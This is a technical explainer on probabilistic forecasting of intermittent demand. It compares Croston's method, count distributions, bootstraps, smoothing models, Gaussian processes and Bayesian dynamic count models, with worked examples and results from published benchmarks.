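According to Petropoulos (2016), in *Another look at estimators for intermittent demand*, Croston's method and its variants forecast the mean demand for every future period. After the third period of the worked case, Croston's forecast is 0.63 units for each later period, which gives a total of 3.2 units over a lead time of five periods. Each TSB forecast is also the same for every future period, so the one made after period 3 is 0.79 units for each of the next five. TSB's values decline in the table because the method makes a new forecast after each empty period.

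Even a perfect estimate of the mean would not tell a planner how much to stock. *Count data and intermittent demand*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, compares an item that sells one unit every ten weeks with one that sells ten units every 100 weeks. Mean demand is 0.1 units a week for both. If demand occurs at random and the lead time is five weeks, the quantiles of lead-time demand are:

| Level | One unit every 10 weeks | Ten units every 100 weeks |
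|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 2 | 10 |

The second item needs less stock than the first at the 95% level but five times as much at the 99% level, so no fixed multiple of the mean would suit both items.

Keeping the size and interval estimates separate recovers some of the missing information, but not all of it. If demand occurs at random, its variance in each period is

μ²(m − 1)/m² + σ²/m,

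where σ² is the variance of the demand sizes. For the example item, the two terms are 1.084 and 1.044. Nearly half of the variance therefore comes from differences between one demand and another, which an average size cannot show.

Croston's method also ignores the time since the last demand. This is correct if many customers buy independently, but the textbook chapter points out that a few customers who restock regularly become more likely to order as time passes since their last order. The forecast for such customers should rise during a run of zeros, but Croston's stays flat and TSB's falls.

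### The search for a model behind the method

One way to get a full distribution would be to find a model of demand for which Croston's forecasts are the best possible, then simulate from it. Croston proposed a model with normally distributed sizes and a constant probability of demand. But *Intermittent Demand Forecasting with Renewal Processes* (Türkmen, Januschowski and colleagues, 2020) points out that a forecaster who believed this model would use the plain averages of all past sizes and intervals. Croston's method gives recent observations more weight, which makes sense only if the averages change over time.

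Shenstone and Hyndman (2003), in *Stochastic models underlying Croston's method for intermittent demand forecasting*, therefore looked for models in which the averages drift. If sizes and intervals follow the standard drifting model for which exponential smoothing gives the best forecast, they can become negative. Modelling their logarithms keeps them positive, but simulated paths then shrink towards zero if smoothing gives the correct mean one step ahead, as in the spare-part example from Snyder and colleagues. Shenstone and Hyndman concluded that any model underlying Croston's method is inconsistent with the properties of intermittent demand, although such a model's forecasts and prediction intervals may still be useful.

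Babai and colleagues defend smoothing despite this inconsistency, as a precaution against changes in demand that sparse data may not reveal. This is a good defence of the point forecast, but it doesn't help much with forecasting a distribution for several periods ahead, because the variance of total demand over those periods depends on whether the mean stays constant or drifts.

Software and researchers deal with the missing model differently. The package fable, according to RDocumentation's *CROSTON*, computes no forecast distribution for Croston's method because the method has no underlying model. Planners who need a stock level usually add a measure of variability afterwards. Croston's own rule was to raise stock to the estimated size of one demand plus a multiple of the average error in forecasting that size. For a lead time of L periods, Babai and colleagues use

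(L + 1) × forecast + k × √((L + 1) × MSE),

where MSE is a smoothed average of past squared errors and k is a safety factor. The extra period allows for the time between stock reviews. This rule treats forecast errors in different periods as independent, the assumption that Prak and colleagues showed leaves too little safety stock.

A planner who wants the probability of a shortage also has to assume a shape for the demand distribution. After the demand in the worked case, Croston's estimates are a size of 2.4 and an interval of 3.8, which imply a 26% chance of demand in the next period. If the size of a demand is one plus a Poisson variable, the 99% quantile of next-period demand is 5 units. If sizes follow a geometric distribution, in which the probability falls by a constant ratio with each additional unit, the quantile is 7 units. Croston's two estimates are the same in both cases, so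 the planner can't use them to choose between the shapes. Later models, including the one in *iETS* (2023), specify from the start how demand varies, and Croston's method and TSB can estimate some forms of the iETS model.

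## How can one item's own history yield a full distribution?

To produce a full distribution, a model must specify how demand varies within a period and how it changes from one period to the next. Local models do this for each item using only that item's sales record.

### Static forecasts

The simplest assumption is that the distribution of demand doesn't change, so a static forecast gives the same distribution for every future period. One version, the empirical distribution, uses past frequencies as probabilities. If an item sold nothing on 17 of the last 28 days, the forecast chance of selling nothing on any future day is 17/28, or 61%.

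The empirical distribution needs no fitting, but it gives zero probability to any demand larger than the largest on record. A 28-day record of the example item has a 24% chance of containing no six-unit day. Even with 72 months of history, as in tests on the RAF parts, the 99% quantile is the largest monthly demand so far.

A fitted distribution with a few parameters can assign probability to demands larger than any in the item's history. For each series, the *fable.intermittent* package by Damato, Zambon and colleagues fits five candidate distributions and keeps the one with the best BIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters.

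Both versions forecast a total by adding independent draws, so the total's variance grows in proportion to the number of periods. Neither accounts for error in its estimates, so their forecast distributions will usually be too narrow over long lead times.

### Five candidate distributions

The five candidates differ in how they link the chance of no demand to the variance:

| Distribution | Probability of zero | Mean | Variance |
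|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | e^(−μ) | μ | μ |
| Negative binomial | p^r | μ = r(1 − p)/p | μ/p |
| Hurdle-shifted Poisson | 1 − π | π(1 + λ) | πλ + π(1 − π)(1 + λ)² |
| Hurdle-shifted negative binomial | 1 − π | π(1 + m) | πv + π(1 − π)(1 + m)² |
| Tweedie | exp(−μ^(2−ρ) / (φ(2 − ρ))) | μ | φμ^ρ |

The negative binomial models demand from customers who arrive at random and order varying amounts, with small orders the most common. In the hurdle-shifted versions, demand occurs with probability π, and its size is one plus a Poisson or negative binomial count. Here m and v are the mean and variance of that negative binomial count.

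Under the Tweedie distribution, demand is also the sum of a random number of orders, but the order sizes are continuous and follow a gamma distribution, a family of right-skewed curves. The power parameter ρ lies between 1 and 2. For the same mean, a larger dispersion φ gives more zeros and a longer tail.

The next table shows each distribution fitted to the example item's true probabilities. The negative binomial matches the item's mean and variance, and the hurdle-shifted Poisson matches its mean and chance of zero. The last two distributions have three parameters and can match all three quantities. For the Tweedie, this requires ρ of about 1.33 and φ of about 2.6. The table rounds the Tweedie's values to whole units.

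| Probability (%) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 60 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Poisson | 42.7 | 36.3 | 15.4 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 4 |
| Negative binomial | 59.5 | 20.2 | 9.5 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 7 |
| Hurdle-shifted Poisson | 60 | 13.0 | 14.6 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Hurdle-shifted negative binomial | 60 | 19.5 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 7 |
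| Tweedie, rounded | 63.8 | 13.6 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6 |

None of the five puts a separate peak at six units, but all except the Poisson come within one unit of the correct 99% quantile. The hurdle-shifted Poisson has the right probability of zero, but its 99% quantile is still too low because a Poisson count has a short tail.

The negative binomial does well here partly by luck. Its mean and variance determine its chance of zero, which happens to be almost right for this item. If a workshop instead bought a box of five hinges on 20% of days and nothing on other days, demand would have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. A negative binomial with those values gives a 63% chance of zero instead of 80%, and its most likely non-zero demand is one unit, which never occurs. It can have only one peak. A hurdle-shifted Poisson can put 80% at zero and a second peak at four and five units.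 The Tweedie can also have a second peak, but with this mean and an 80% chance of zero, its variance is at least about 4.5, more than the actual 4.

When the data are whole numbers, a Tweedie model can appear to fit far better than it does, because of the flaw in the log score described earlier. As ρ approaches 1, the order sizes become nearly identical, and the density above zero turns into a row of narrow spikes that may fall on the whole numbers. This may be why the values of ρ clustered around 1.1 when Damato, Azzimonti and Corani (2025) fitted Tweedie models to about 40,000 series in *Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood*. The static version in *fable.intermittent* avoids the problem by integrating the density from half a unit below each whole number to half a unit above it.

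### Resampling the past

Bootstrap methods build future paths out of pieces of the item's own history. The best known comes from Willemain, Smart and Schwarz (2004), in *A new approach to forecasting intermittent demand for service parts inventories*. It works as follows:

1. Estimate from the record how often demand occurs after a period with demand, and how often after a period without. These two probabilities define a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one.
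2. Starting from the latest period, simulate a sequence of periods with and without demand up to the horizon.
3. For each period with demand, draw a size X at random from the item's past demands.
4. "Jitter" each size by replacing it with 1 + INT(X + Z√X), where Z is a draw from a standard bell curve and INT drops the fraction. If the result is zero or negative, keep X.
5. Add up the path to get one value of lead-time demand, and repeat many times.

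The Markov chain allows days with sales to cluster, which makes totals more uncertain. Suppose the example item still sold on 40% of days, but the chance of a sale was 60% after a day with a sale and 27% after a day without one. The variance of its five-day total would rise from 10.6 to 14.4.

Jittering allows demands that have never occurred, but it also makes small demands larger. A recorded demand of one unit stays at one only half the time. It becomes two units 34% of the time and three or more 16% of the time, so its average rises to about 1.7, a considerable overestimate for an item that mostly sells singly.

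Zhou and Viswanathan (2011), in *Comparison of a new bootstrapping method with parametric approaches for safety stock*, tested a different bootstrap, which draws past intervals between demands and past sizes separately. It places the first demand after one interval, the next after another, and so on up to the horizon. This can reproduce the pattern of customers who order regularly. If a garage orders exactly every four weeks, every simulated path contains seven orders in 28 weeks, whereas a Markov chain does not track how long ago the last order came. But the method needs a long record, and the average RAF part has eight demands, which give only seven intervals.

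### Do bootstraps beat simple methods?

Willemain and colleagues reported that their bootstrap was significantly more accurate than exponential smoothing and Croston's method. Gardner and Koehler (2005), in *Comments on a patented bootstrapping method for forecasting intermittent demand*, objected that the comparison had handicapped both rivals. For exponential smoothing, it had calculated the standard deviation of lead-time demand as s√L, where s is the standard deviation one period ahead and L is the lead time. That formula assumes independent demand with a constant mean. If the mean drifts in the way that makes exponential smoothing the right method, the correct multiplier of s is

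√(L + α(L − 1)L(1 + α(2L − 1)/6)).

With α = 0.2 and a lead time of six periods, the correct standard deviation is about 50% larger than the one used in the comparison, and with α = 0.4 it is more than twice as large. The distributions used for exponential smoothing were therefore much too narrow. Gardner and Koehler also objected that the comparison assumed a normal distribution for the competing methods and left out later versions of Croston's method, such as the bias-corrected one.

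In *Forecasting intermittent inventory demands*, Syntetos, Babai and Gardner (2015) ran a fairer test. They paired exponential smoothing, Croston's method and its bias-corrected version with a negative binomial distribution, and estimated the distribution's variance from past forecast errors over the lead time plus the review period. They then simulated stock control for 4,076 items of costume jewellery with a one-week lead time and 3,055 electronic spare parts with a three-month lead time.

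For the jewellery, the Markov bootstrap was slightly better at high service targets. With $175,000 invested in stock, its share of replenishment cycles without shortages was about one percentage point higher than that of the other methods. For the electronics, exponential smoothing was about one point better with €40 million invested, and the bootstrap was half a point better with €65 million. The difference in unmet orders was larger. With €35 million invested, exponential smoothing left €1.4 million of orders waiting, compared with €2.2 million for the bootstrap. No method performed well on the electronics parts, whose records contain many outliers. With a 99% target, exponential smoothing avoided shortages in only 95% of cycles.

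Syntetos and colleagues doubt that the bootstrap is worth its extra complexity, and their results support that doubt. One likely reason is that the smoothing methods use their past errors, which include errors in the estimated mean, while the bootstrap treats the record as the true distribution. The patent's owner says its commercial software differs from the tested algorithm in several important ways, so the results may not apply to that product.

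The evidence on the interval bootstrap is similar. Zhou and Viswanathan found that it beat a parametric method on simulated data with long histories, but that the parametric method seemed better on real industry data. *On the performance of adjusted bootstrapping methods for intermittent demand forecasting* reports that starting every simulated lead time with a demand made both bootstraps give better service for their cost than the original versions did on more than 9,000 spare parts. This adjustment makes sense if firms reorder just after a sale. However, the reported gain is not over simpler methods.

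### Smoothing with a count distribution

Static forecasts and bootstraps cannot follow a lasting change in demand. To follow such changes, Snyder and colleagues combined exponential smoothing with a count distribution. Smoothing updates the mean after every period, and the distribution around that mean is Poisson, negative binomial or hurdle-shifted Poisson. In the hurdle version, the chance that a period has any demand also changes over time.

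The undamped models use ordinary exponential smoothing, in which each surprise changes the forecast permanently. The damped models add a pull towards a long-run mean μ̄:

μ ← αy + θμ̄ + (1 − α − θ)μ

Here y is the latest demand and θ sets the strength of the pull. Both kinds need simulated sample paths beyond the first period, and the choice between them has a large effect on long horizons. The next table uses a negative binomial model with the example item's mean and variance, and sets α and θ to 0.1. It gives the standard deviation of total demand in units:

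| Days in total | Constant mean | Damped | Undamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 28 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 19.2 |

For their car-parts test, Snyder and colleagues fitted each model to the first 45 months of 1,046 series and forecast the remaining six. On average, these parts had demand every 2.5 months, and their variance was 1.9 times their mean. The table shows how far each model reduced the ranked probability score relative to a Poisson distribution with a constant mean, converted from the log ratios in the paper:

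| Model | One month ahead | Six-month total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant mean, hurdle-shifted Poisson | 9% | 2% |
| Constant mean, negative binomial | 13% | 11% |
| Damped Poisson | 15% | 28% |
| Damped hurdle-shifted Poisson | 20% | 29% |
| Damped negative binomial | 23% | 34% |
| Undamped Poisson | 17% | 32% |
| Undamped hurdle-shifted Poisson | 20% | 31% |
| Undamped negative binomial | 24% | 36% |
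| Croston's method with a count distribution | 17% | 25% |

For the six-month total, letting the mean change mattered more than the shape of the distribution. An undamped Poisson model reduced the score by 32%, while a negative binomial with a constant mean reduced it by only 11%. The negative binomial was still the best of the three shapes for every type of mean. The version of Croston's method in the last row assumes that sizes are one plus a Poisson count and that intervals are geometric. It did worse than the smoothing models with a negative binomial.

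Snyder and colleagues prefer the undamped version, partly because it has fewer parameters to estimate, but their test can hardly show which version is better, because the standard deviations of the damped and undamped models in the example are almost the same over six periods and differ greatly only at longer horizons. For the negative binomial, the log score slightly favoured the damped version.

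When Snyder and colleagues used a standard selection criterion to pick one of nine models for each part, the forecasts were slightly worse than when they used the damped negative binomial for all parts. They suggest that a constant mean may be better for parts that sell only one or two units a year, but their test excluded most of these parts.

### Separate models for occurrence and size

In the negative binomial models, only the mean changes over time. The iETS model by Svetunkov and Boylan smooths the chance of a sale and the size of demands separately, as Croston's method does. It updates its estimates by multiplication rather than addition, which keeps them positive. According to Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, it selects one of five models of occurrence and uses a gamma distribution for sizes. Some of the occurrence models can represent demand that is building up or dying out. A formula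 gives the mean for any horizon, but the full distribution requires simulating sample paths.

Published scores for iETS differ. In the 2025 tests by Damato, Azzimonti and Corani, its scaled 99% quantile score on M5 was 3.23, far worse than the 1.25 of the empirical distribution, which reuses past frequencies. A year later, Damato, Rubattu and colleagues reported 1.39 for iETS and 1.24 for the empirical distribution on nearly the same series. Since the empirical distribution's score barely changed, the most likely explanation is a change in the iETS software or its settings. Even the later iETS score is worse than the empirical distribution's, although iETS did better at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels.

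TWEES, by Damato, Zambon and colleagues, also tracks occurrence separately but combines the results in a single Tweedie distribution. It runs two damped recursions, one for the mean μ and one for the chance of demand π:

μ ← α₁y + θ₁μ̄ + (1 − α₁ − θ₁)μ

π ← α₂o + θ₂π̄ + (1 − α₂ − θ₂)π

Here o is 1 if demand occurred and 0 if not, and μ̄ and π̄ are the averages over the item's history. A Tweedie distribution with a given mean, power and dispersion already has a fixed chance of zero, so π cannot vary freely. TWEES resolves this by setting the dispersion so that the chance of zero equals 1 − π:

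φ = μ^(2−ρ) / ((2 − ρ) × (−ln(1 − π)))

Suppose the forecast for the example item starts at its long-run mean and chance of demand, with all four smoothing parameters at 0.1 and ρ at 1.33. The forecast for the next day then depends on today's demand as follows:

| Demand today | Mean | Chance of demand | Dispersion | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.85 | 40% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 36% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
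| 1 | 0.87 | 46% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.37 | 46% | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A one-unit sale and a six-unit sale raise the chance of demand by the same amount. The one-unit sale lowers the forecast variance because it is evidence of frequent, small demands, while the six-unit sale more than doubles it. If the dispersion were fixed at its starting value, the chance of demand would depend only on the mean. The chance of demand would then rise to 50% after a six-unit sale but stay at 40% after a one-unit sale, although both are equally good evidence that customers are coming.

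For longer horizons, TWEES simulates both recursions forward, and the pull towards long-run averages limits how far the paths can drift. The model has seven parameters to estimate, which is a lot for a part with eight recorded demands, but it was still among the most accurate of the eleven methods that Damato, Zambon and colleagues benchmarked.

Score-driven models, another alternative to plain smoothing, update the parameters of the chosen distribution according to how the latest demand changes its fit. Antonio Filho (2021), in *Intermittent demand forecasting in retail*, applied several of these models to data from a large Brazilian retail chain and got the best results with a hurdle Poisson distribution.

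### A curve with uncertainty around it

The smoothing models treat their current estimate of the mean as exact. TweedieGP (Damato, Azzimonti and Corani, 2025) instead gives a probability distribution for the mean. It assumes that a smooth, unseen curve f(t) determines mean demand over time, and describes that curve with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves.

Before any data arrive, every point on the curve has the same average c and standard deviation s. The correlation between two points d periods apart is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ sets how quickly the curve can change. The model turns the curve f into a positive mean, ln(1 + e^f), and demand follows a Tweedie distribution with that mean. The power and dispersion are the same for every period of a series.

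The sales record then narrows the range of plausible curves. This range can't be calculated exactly with a Tweedie distribution, so the method approximates it with a Gaussian distribution, which it can extend to future periods by formula. To forecast, the method draws a curve covering all h periods, draws each period's demand from the corresponding Tweedie distribution, and repeats this 50,000 times. Unlike autoregressive sampling, it never feeds simulated demands back into the model, but the demands on a path are still related because they share one curve.

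Uncertainty about the mean grows with the horizon and then levels off. If ℓ is 30 days, the correlation between two values of the curve is 0.999 when they are one day apart, 0.65 at 28 days and 0.01 at 90 days. A forecast three months ahead therefore returns almost entirely to c and s. The method allows for uncertainty about the curve but treats the fitted values of c, s, ℓ, the power and the dispersion as exact, so its distributions may be somewhat too narrow when the history is short.

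Damato, Azzimonti and Corani tested the model on series with an ADI above 1.32 from five datasets, alongside a version with a negative binomial distribution. These are the average scaled 99% quantile scores, where lower is better:

| Method | M5 | Online shop | Auto | Carparts | RAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical distribution | 1.25 | 3.02 | 4.32 | 1.86 | 2.12 |
| Markov bootstrap | 1.40 | 2.98 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 2.21 |
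| iETS | 3.23 | 4.30 | 3.16 | 3.11 | 3.72 |
| Gaussian process, negative binomial | 1.16 | 3.22 | 2.45 | 1.65 | 2.21 |
| Gaussian process, Tweedie | 1.16 | 2.98 | 2.56 | 1.56 | 2.09 |

TweedieGP had or tied for the best score on four of the five datasets. On M5, the choice of distribution mattered less than the Gaussian process, as both versions scored 1.16. On the RAF parts, TweedieGP was barely better than the empirical distribution at the 99% level and slightly worse at 90% (1.14 against 1.10). Each part has so few demands that there is little change over time to model.

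The table also shows that jittering helped when the history was short. The Auto series had only 18 months, too few for past frequencies to show how high demand can go, and the bootstrap's score was about 40% lower than the empirical distribution's. The M5 series had 1,941 days, and the bootstrap did worse than the empirical distribution, probably because jittering makes one-unit sales larger.

TweedieGP took about two seconds per M5 series on a laptop, or about 17 hours for all 29,003 series if run one after another. iETS took less than half as long.

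### Why the Tweedie loss is not a Tweedie distribution

Many machine-learning packages offer a "Tweedie loss", which was popular in the M5 competition. For a forecast mean μ and actual demand y, it is

−y × μ^(1−ρ)/(1 − ρ) + μ^(2−ρ)/(2 − ρ).

This is part of the negative log of the Tweedie density. The full density for positive demand also contains the dispersion φ and a factor A(y), an infinite sum that is slow to compute. The loss sets both to 1. This is harmless for estimating the mean, because A(y) does not depend on μ. The expected loss is lowest when μ equals mean demand, so a model trained this way produces a valid point forecast.

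The loss leaves out A(y), which varies with demand, so the loss alone does not give the distribution's shape. Damato, Azzimonti and Corani show that treating the loss as a density and rescaling it to integrate to 1 gives an exponential distribution, which has a short tail and no lump of probability at zero. For the example item, with a mean of 0.85 and ρ = 1.33, the 99% quantile of that distribution is about 1.5 units, compared with 6 for the properly fitted Tweedie.

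Putting the trained mean into a real Tweedie distribution does not solve the problem either, because the forecaster still needs a value for φ. With φ = 1, the example item would have a 26% chance of no demand instead of 60%.

To measure the effect, Damato, Azzimonti and Corani trained their Gaussian process with the simplified formula. On M5, the score for median forecasts worsened only slightly, from 1.79 to 1.80, but the 99% quantile score rose from 1.16 to 1.37. The 99% quantile score also rose on the online shop's data, from 2.98 to 3.39, but hardly changed on the Auto and Carparts data.

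## How does a Bayesian dynamic count model simulate the next two weeks?

The models in the previous section use only an item's own sales. The dynamic count mixture model of Berry and West also uses the item's price and the day of the week, and it can take weekly patterns from the sales of related items. As a Bayesian model, it describes each unknown quantity by a probability distribution, which it updates as sales come in. Berry and West developed it for supermarkets, which needed new forecasts every day for each of the next 14 days.

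### Whether anything sells, and how much

On any day, the item sells with probability π. If it sells, the number of units is one plus a Poisson count with mean μ. This is the hurdle-shifted Poisson distribution again, but here π and μ change from day to day:

ln(π/(1 − π)) = level + price effect + weekday effect

ln μ = level + price effect + weekday effect

Each of the two equations has its own coefficients: one for the level, one for the price and six for the weekly pattern. If the example item has a 40% chance of selling on an ordinary day, the left side of the first equation is −0.41. A Saturday effect of 0.4 raises it to about zero, which means a 50% chance.

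The model stores a mean and a variance for each coefficient, along with the covariances between them. When the item sells, it updates the equation for μ as follows:

1. Add up the effects to get a mean and variance for ln μ.
2. Choose the gamma distribution for μ that matches them. Because μ is uncertain, the forecast for the units beyond the first is negative binomial rather than Poisson.
3. Update the gamma distribution with the day's sales, which takes only a simple formula.
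4. Pass the change in ln μ back to the coefficients, with larger corrections for those that contributed more of the uncertainty.

The equation for π works the same way, with a beta distribution instead of a gamma. A day without sales changes only the equation for π, because it gives no information about how much customers buy when they do buy.

These updates are fast but approximate. They carry forward only means and variances instead of whole distributions, as King and Kowal (2021) point out in *Warped Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series of Counts*. West (2019), in *Bayesian Forecasting of Multivariate Time Series*, considers this approximation highly accurate. King and Kowal's model treats counts as rounded values of an unseen continuous series, which allows exact updates.

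### Drifting coefficients and extra variation

Customers' habits change, so the model lets its coefficients change too. Each night, it divides the variance of each coefficient by a discount factor δ, which increases the variance by about 1% if δ is 0.99 and by about 0.1% if δ is 0.999. A larger variance means more uncertainty about the coefficient, so new sales can change its estimate more.

Discounting therefore gives old data less weight. In a model with only a level, the weight of a day's sales halves after about 69 days if δ is 0.99 and about 693 days if δ is 0.999. Berry and West used 0.99 for the size of sales and 0.999 for the chance of a sale. A value of 1 would mean no drift.

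Drift is gradual, so it cannot explain a single day with exceptionally high sales. For this, the model has an optional random effect, a separate shock to ln μ each day that does not carry over to the next. A second discount factor, ρ, sets its size. If ln μ has variance q without the random effect, it has variance q/ρ with it. For units beyond the first with mean m, the forecast variance is then approximately

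m(1 + mq/ρ).

If q is 0.02, setting ρ to 0.2 raises the variance from 10.6 to 17.1 for an item that averages nine units beyond the first, but only from 1.02 to 1.10 for an item that averages one. The random effect therefore raises the variance much more for fast sellers than for slow ones. To match the variance of the example item's demand sizes, ρ would have to be about 0.017, far below the values that Berry and West tried.

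### Simulating 14 days

Berry and West use autoregressive sampling. For each path, the computer goes through these steps:

1. Draw whether the item sells tomorrow.
2. If it does, draw the number of units beyond the first and add one.
3. Treat the result as real sales and update the coefficients.
4. Increase the variances according to the discount factors, and move on to the next day's weekday and price.
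5. Repeat until day 14.

The next path starts again from today's actual estimates. The table shows the first four days of a path for the example item, simulated with a simplified model that has no drift, price effects or weekday effects. The starting estimates carry as much weight as 100 days of data, 40 of them with sales.

| Day | Chance of a sale | Mean units if it sells | Simulated sales |
|---|---|---|---|
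| 1 | 40.0% | 2.13 | 0 |
| 2 | 39.6% | 2.13 | 6 |
| 3 | 40.2% | 2.22 | 1 |
| 4 | 40.8% | 2.19 | 0 |

The simulated sale of six units on day 2 raises the expected size of later sales on this path. Updating on this sale is correct, even though it isn't real evidence, because the true mean is uncertain. If the true mean is higher than estimated, sales will tend to be high throughout the fortnight, and paths with high early sales represent that possibility. The earlier method of drawing one plausible mean for each path has the same effect.

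In this simplified model, the 14-day total has a variance of 24.4. Drawing each day separately would give 21.6, which is 11% less. Both are below the true variance of 29.8 because the model's distribution of sizes has too short a tail, so it produces too few six-unit days. For this item, the short tail lowers the variance more than ignoring the link between days does.

### Questions that need whole paths

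Berry and West give examples of questions that a manager can answer by counting paths, such as how much the item will have sold by each day, how likely total sales are to exceed a given level, and how many of the 14 days will have no sales. Separate distributions for each day are not enough to answer these questions.

The shop described earlier sells an item on 70% of days when builders are working nearby and on 10% of other days. If the two situations are equally common and each lasts a whole fortnight, the chance of a sale on any given day is 40%, the same as for the example item. But the chance of at least 12 days without sales in the fortnight is 42%, compared with 4% for the example item, whose sales are independent from day to day.

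Berry and West regard the full predictive distribution as the forecast and any single number as a decision drawn from it. West adds that statistical checks are only a first test, and that forecasters should ultimately judge a model by the decisions it supports. The supermarket studies report calibration and forecast errors but do not simulate stock decisions.

Simulating paths is slow because every simulated day needs its own update. Lavine, Cron and West (2020), in *Bayesian Computation in Dynamic Latent Factor Models*, found a shortcut that draws the demand levels for all the days at once, with the right correlations, then draws sales from them. It leaves the distribution for each day unchanged. In a test with a Poisson model, it produced 100,000 paths of 14 days in 2.15 seconds instead of 292, and the distribution of total sales was almost identical. At these speeds, simulating 5,000 paths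 for every M5 series would take about an hour instead of five days.

Each day for six months, Lavine and colleagues also forecast sales of two soda items over the next seven days. The forecasts of weekly totals appeared well calibrated. In the forecast made on 30 December, the demand levels for most of the following days were positively correlated. The level for New Year's Eve was almost uncorrelated with the others because the model had a separate effect for that holiday.

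### A slow seller and a fast seller

Berry and West used data on 179 pasta products in one US supermarket, covering 2,192 days from July 2009 to July 2015. Their published examples show only six products, all spaghetti. For two of these, they ran the model on a year of sales. On each day of the following year, they simulated 5,000 sales paths for the next 14 days.

The slow seller averaged 0.9 units a day and sold nothing on 52% of days. The model's 50% intervals for the next day contained actual sales 57% of the time, which is not concerning with such low counts. The randomized probability integral transform also showed good calibration.

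The fast seller averaged 9.6 units, had no sales on 1.6% of days and occasionally sold more than 40. Its forecast intervals contained actual sales too rarely at one, seven and 14 days ahead because the model gave too little probability to very high sales. Berry and West added a random effect with ρ = 0.2, which they chose using the first year of data. This widened the intervals and brought both coverage and the probability integral transform close to the ideal.

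The random effect therefore solved the problem it was designed for in the case of an item that sells almost every day. The study does not show whether it would correct the upper tail of the forecast for an item with rare, large orders.

### Taking the weekly pattern from total sales

Weekday effects are hard to estimate for slow sellers. After ten weeks, the example item's Saturday effect still had a standard error of about 0.50 units. If 17 such items had the same weekday pattern and otherwise independent sales, averaging over them would reduce the standard error to about 0.12.

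Berry and West therefore estimate the weekly pattern from the total sales of all spaghetti in the shop. They use a separate model of the total to simulate plausible values for each day's effect, and use these values in the models for individual items. Each item needs only one coefficient instead of six for the weekly pattern in each equation. A coefficient of 1 means that the item follows the overall pattern exactly. Because the item models otherwise run separately, computing time grows only in proportion to the number of items.

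They applied this to 17 spaghetti items over 200 days, forecasting the next 14 days on each of the last 100 days. The table shows how much the shared pattern reduced errors for the four items they report, averaged over the 14 horizons. The squared errors use the forecast mean and the absolute errors use the forecast median.

| Mean daily sales | Days without sales | Squared error | Absolute error | Ranked probability score |
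|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 1% | 6% | 2.8% | 7% |
| 3.2 | 15% | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| 2.4 | 19% | 3% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 4% | 0% | 3% |

The effect of the horizon varied between items. For the fastest seller, the largest reductions in squared error were 8% to 10%, at ten or more days ahead. For the item that sold 3.2 units a day, the reductions were 9% to 13% at several horizons between two and nine days, and 1% to 5% at ten to 13 days. For the slowest item, the large reductions were scattered across horizons. That item probably sold on only about nine of the 100 test days, so much of its variation between horizons may be due to chance.

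For both versions of the model, Berry and West report the best result from four values of ρ, chosen separately for each item, metric and horizon. A shop would have to choose ρ before knowing the outcome, so its forecast errors would probably be somewhat larger. Reporting only the best results also makes small differences between the two versions less reliable.

Bai and Chu provide evidence from many more series, but their model shares information about the level of demand, not weekly patterns. Where sharing helped on sparse series with short histories, it mainly improved forecasts of whether an item would sell rather than how much. Sharing information about slow sellers may therefore be more useful in the equation for π.

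### From baskets to units

A day's sales of six units could come from six customers or from one. Berry and colleagues use till records to separate these cases. They apply the dynamic count mixture model to the number of baskets that contain the item, then model how many units are in each basket.

The second part is a cascade of conditional probabilities. The first is the probability that a basket with at least one unit contains more than one, the second is the probability that a basket with more than one contains more than two, and so on. If the first four probabilities are 30%, 30%, 40% and 30%, multiplying them gives about a 1% chance that a basket with at least one unit contains more than four. Each probability can drift over time and respond to promotions.

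To simulate a day's sales, the computer first draws the number of baskets. If there are 20, it might then draw that six of them contain more than one unit, two of those six contain more than two, one contains more than three and none contains more than four. The day's sales are 20 + 6 + 2 + 1 = 29 units. For later days, it updates each part of the model on the simulated values, as before.

Berry and colleagues argue that a cascade is the right way to predict rare large purchases because the data can support an estimate of each conditional probability, even if their product is tiny. But if the probabilities are constant, multiplying their observed frequencies gives the observed share of large baskets. The cascade can improve on that share only by using extra information, such as whether a promotion makes people buy two instead of one.

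Berry and colleagues stop the cascade at four units, so larger baskets need separate treatment. One option is to leave their size unspecified and forecast only the chance that one occurs. This avoids guessing the size of bulk orders, but the forecast then has no mean and only upper and lower bounds on its quantiles. With 20 baskets a day and a 1% chance that each is large, a large basket occurs on about one day in five and in about 95% of fortnights, so almost every simulated 14-day total would include a basket of unspecified size. Berry and colleagues instead draw the sizes of large baskets from past ones, so no simulated basket can be larger than the largest on record.

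The case study covers three spaghetti items in one shop over 762 days from June 2015. After using three weeks of data to set starting values and a year for training, the study forecast the next 14 days on each of 332 days. The benchmark was a dynamic count mixture model of daily sales with a separate weekly pattern for each item. The table shows how much lower the errors were than the benchmark's, averaged over the 14 horizons, when the cascade was combined with a weekly pattern shared across spaghetti items. The study used the best point forecast for each metric, which is the median for absolute error and the (−1)-median for percentage error.

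| Baskets a day | Units per basket | Absolute error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.8 | 1.46 | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| 19.8 | 1.44 | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 4.7 | 1.53 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The full model had the lowest absolute error at every horizon for all three items. For the item in the first row, its advantage in percentage error was largest 1 to 6 days ahead. For the item in the second row, its advantage in absolute error was largest 7 to 14 days ahead. For the slowest item, it had the lowest percentage error at 10 of the 14 horizons.

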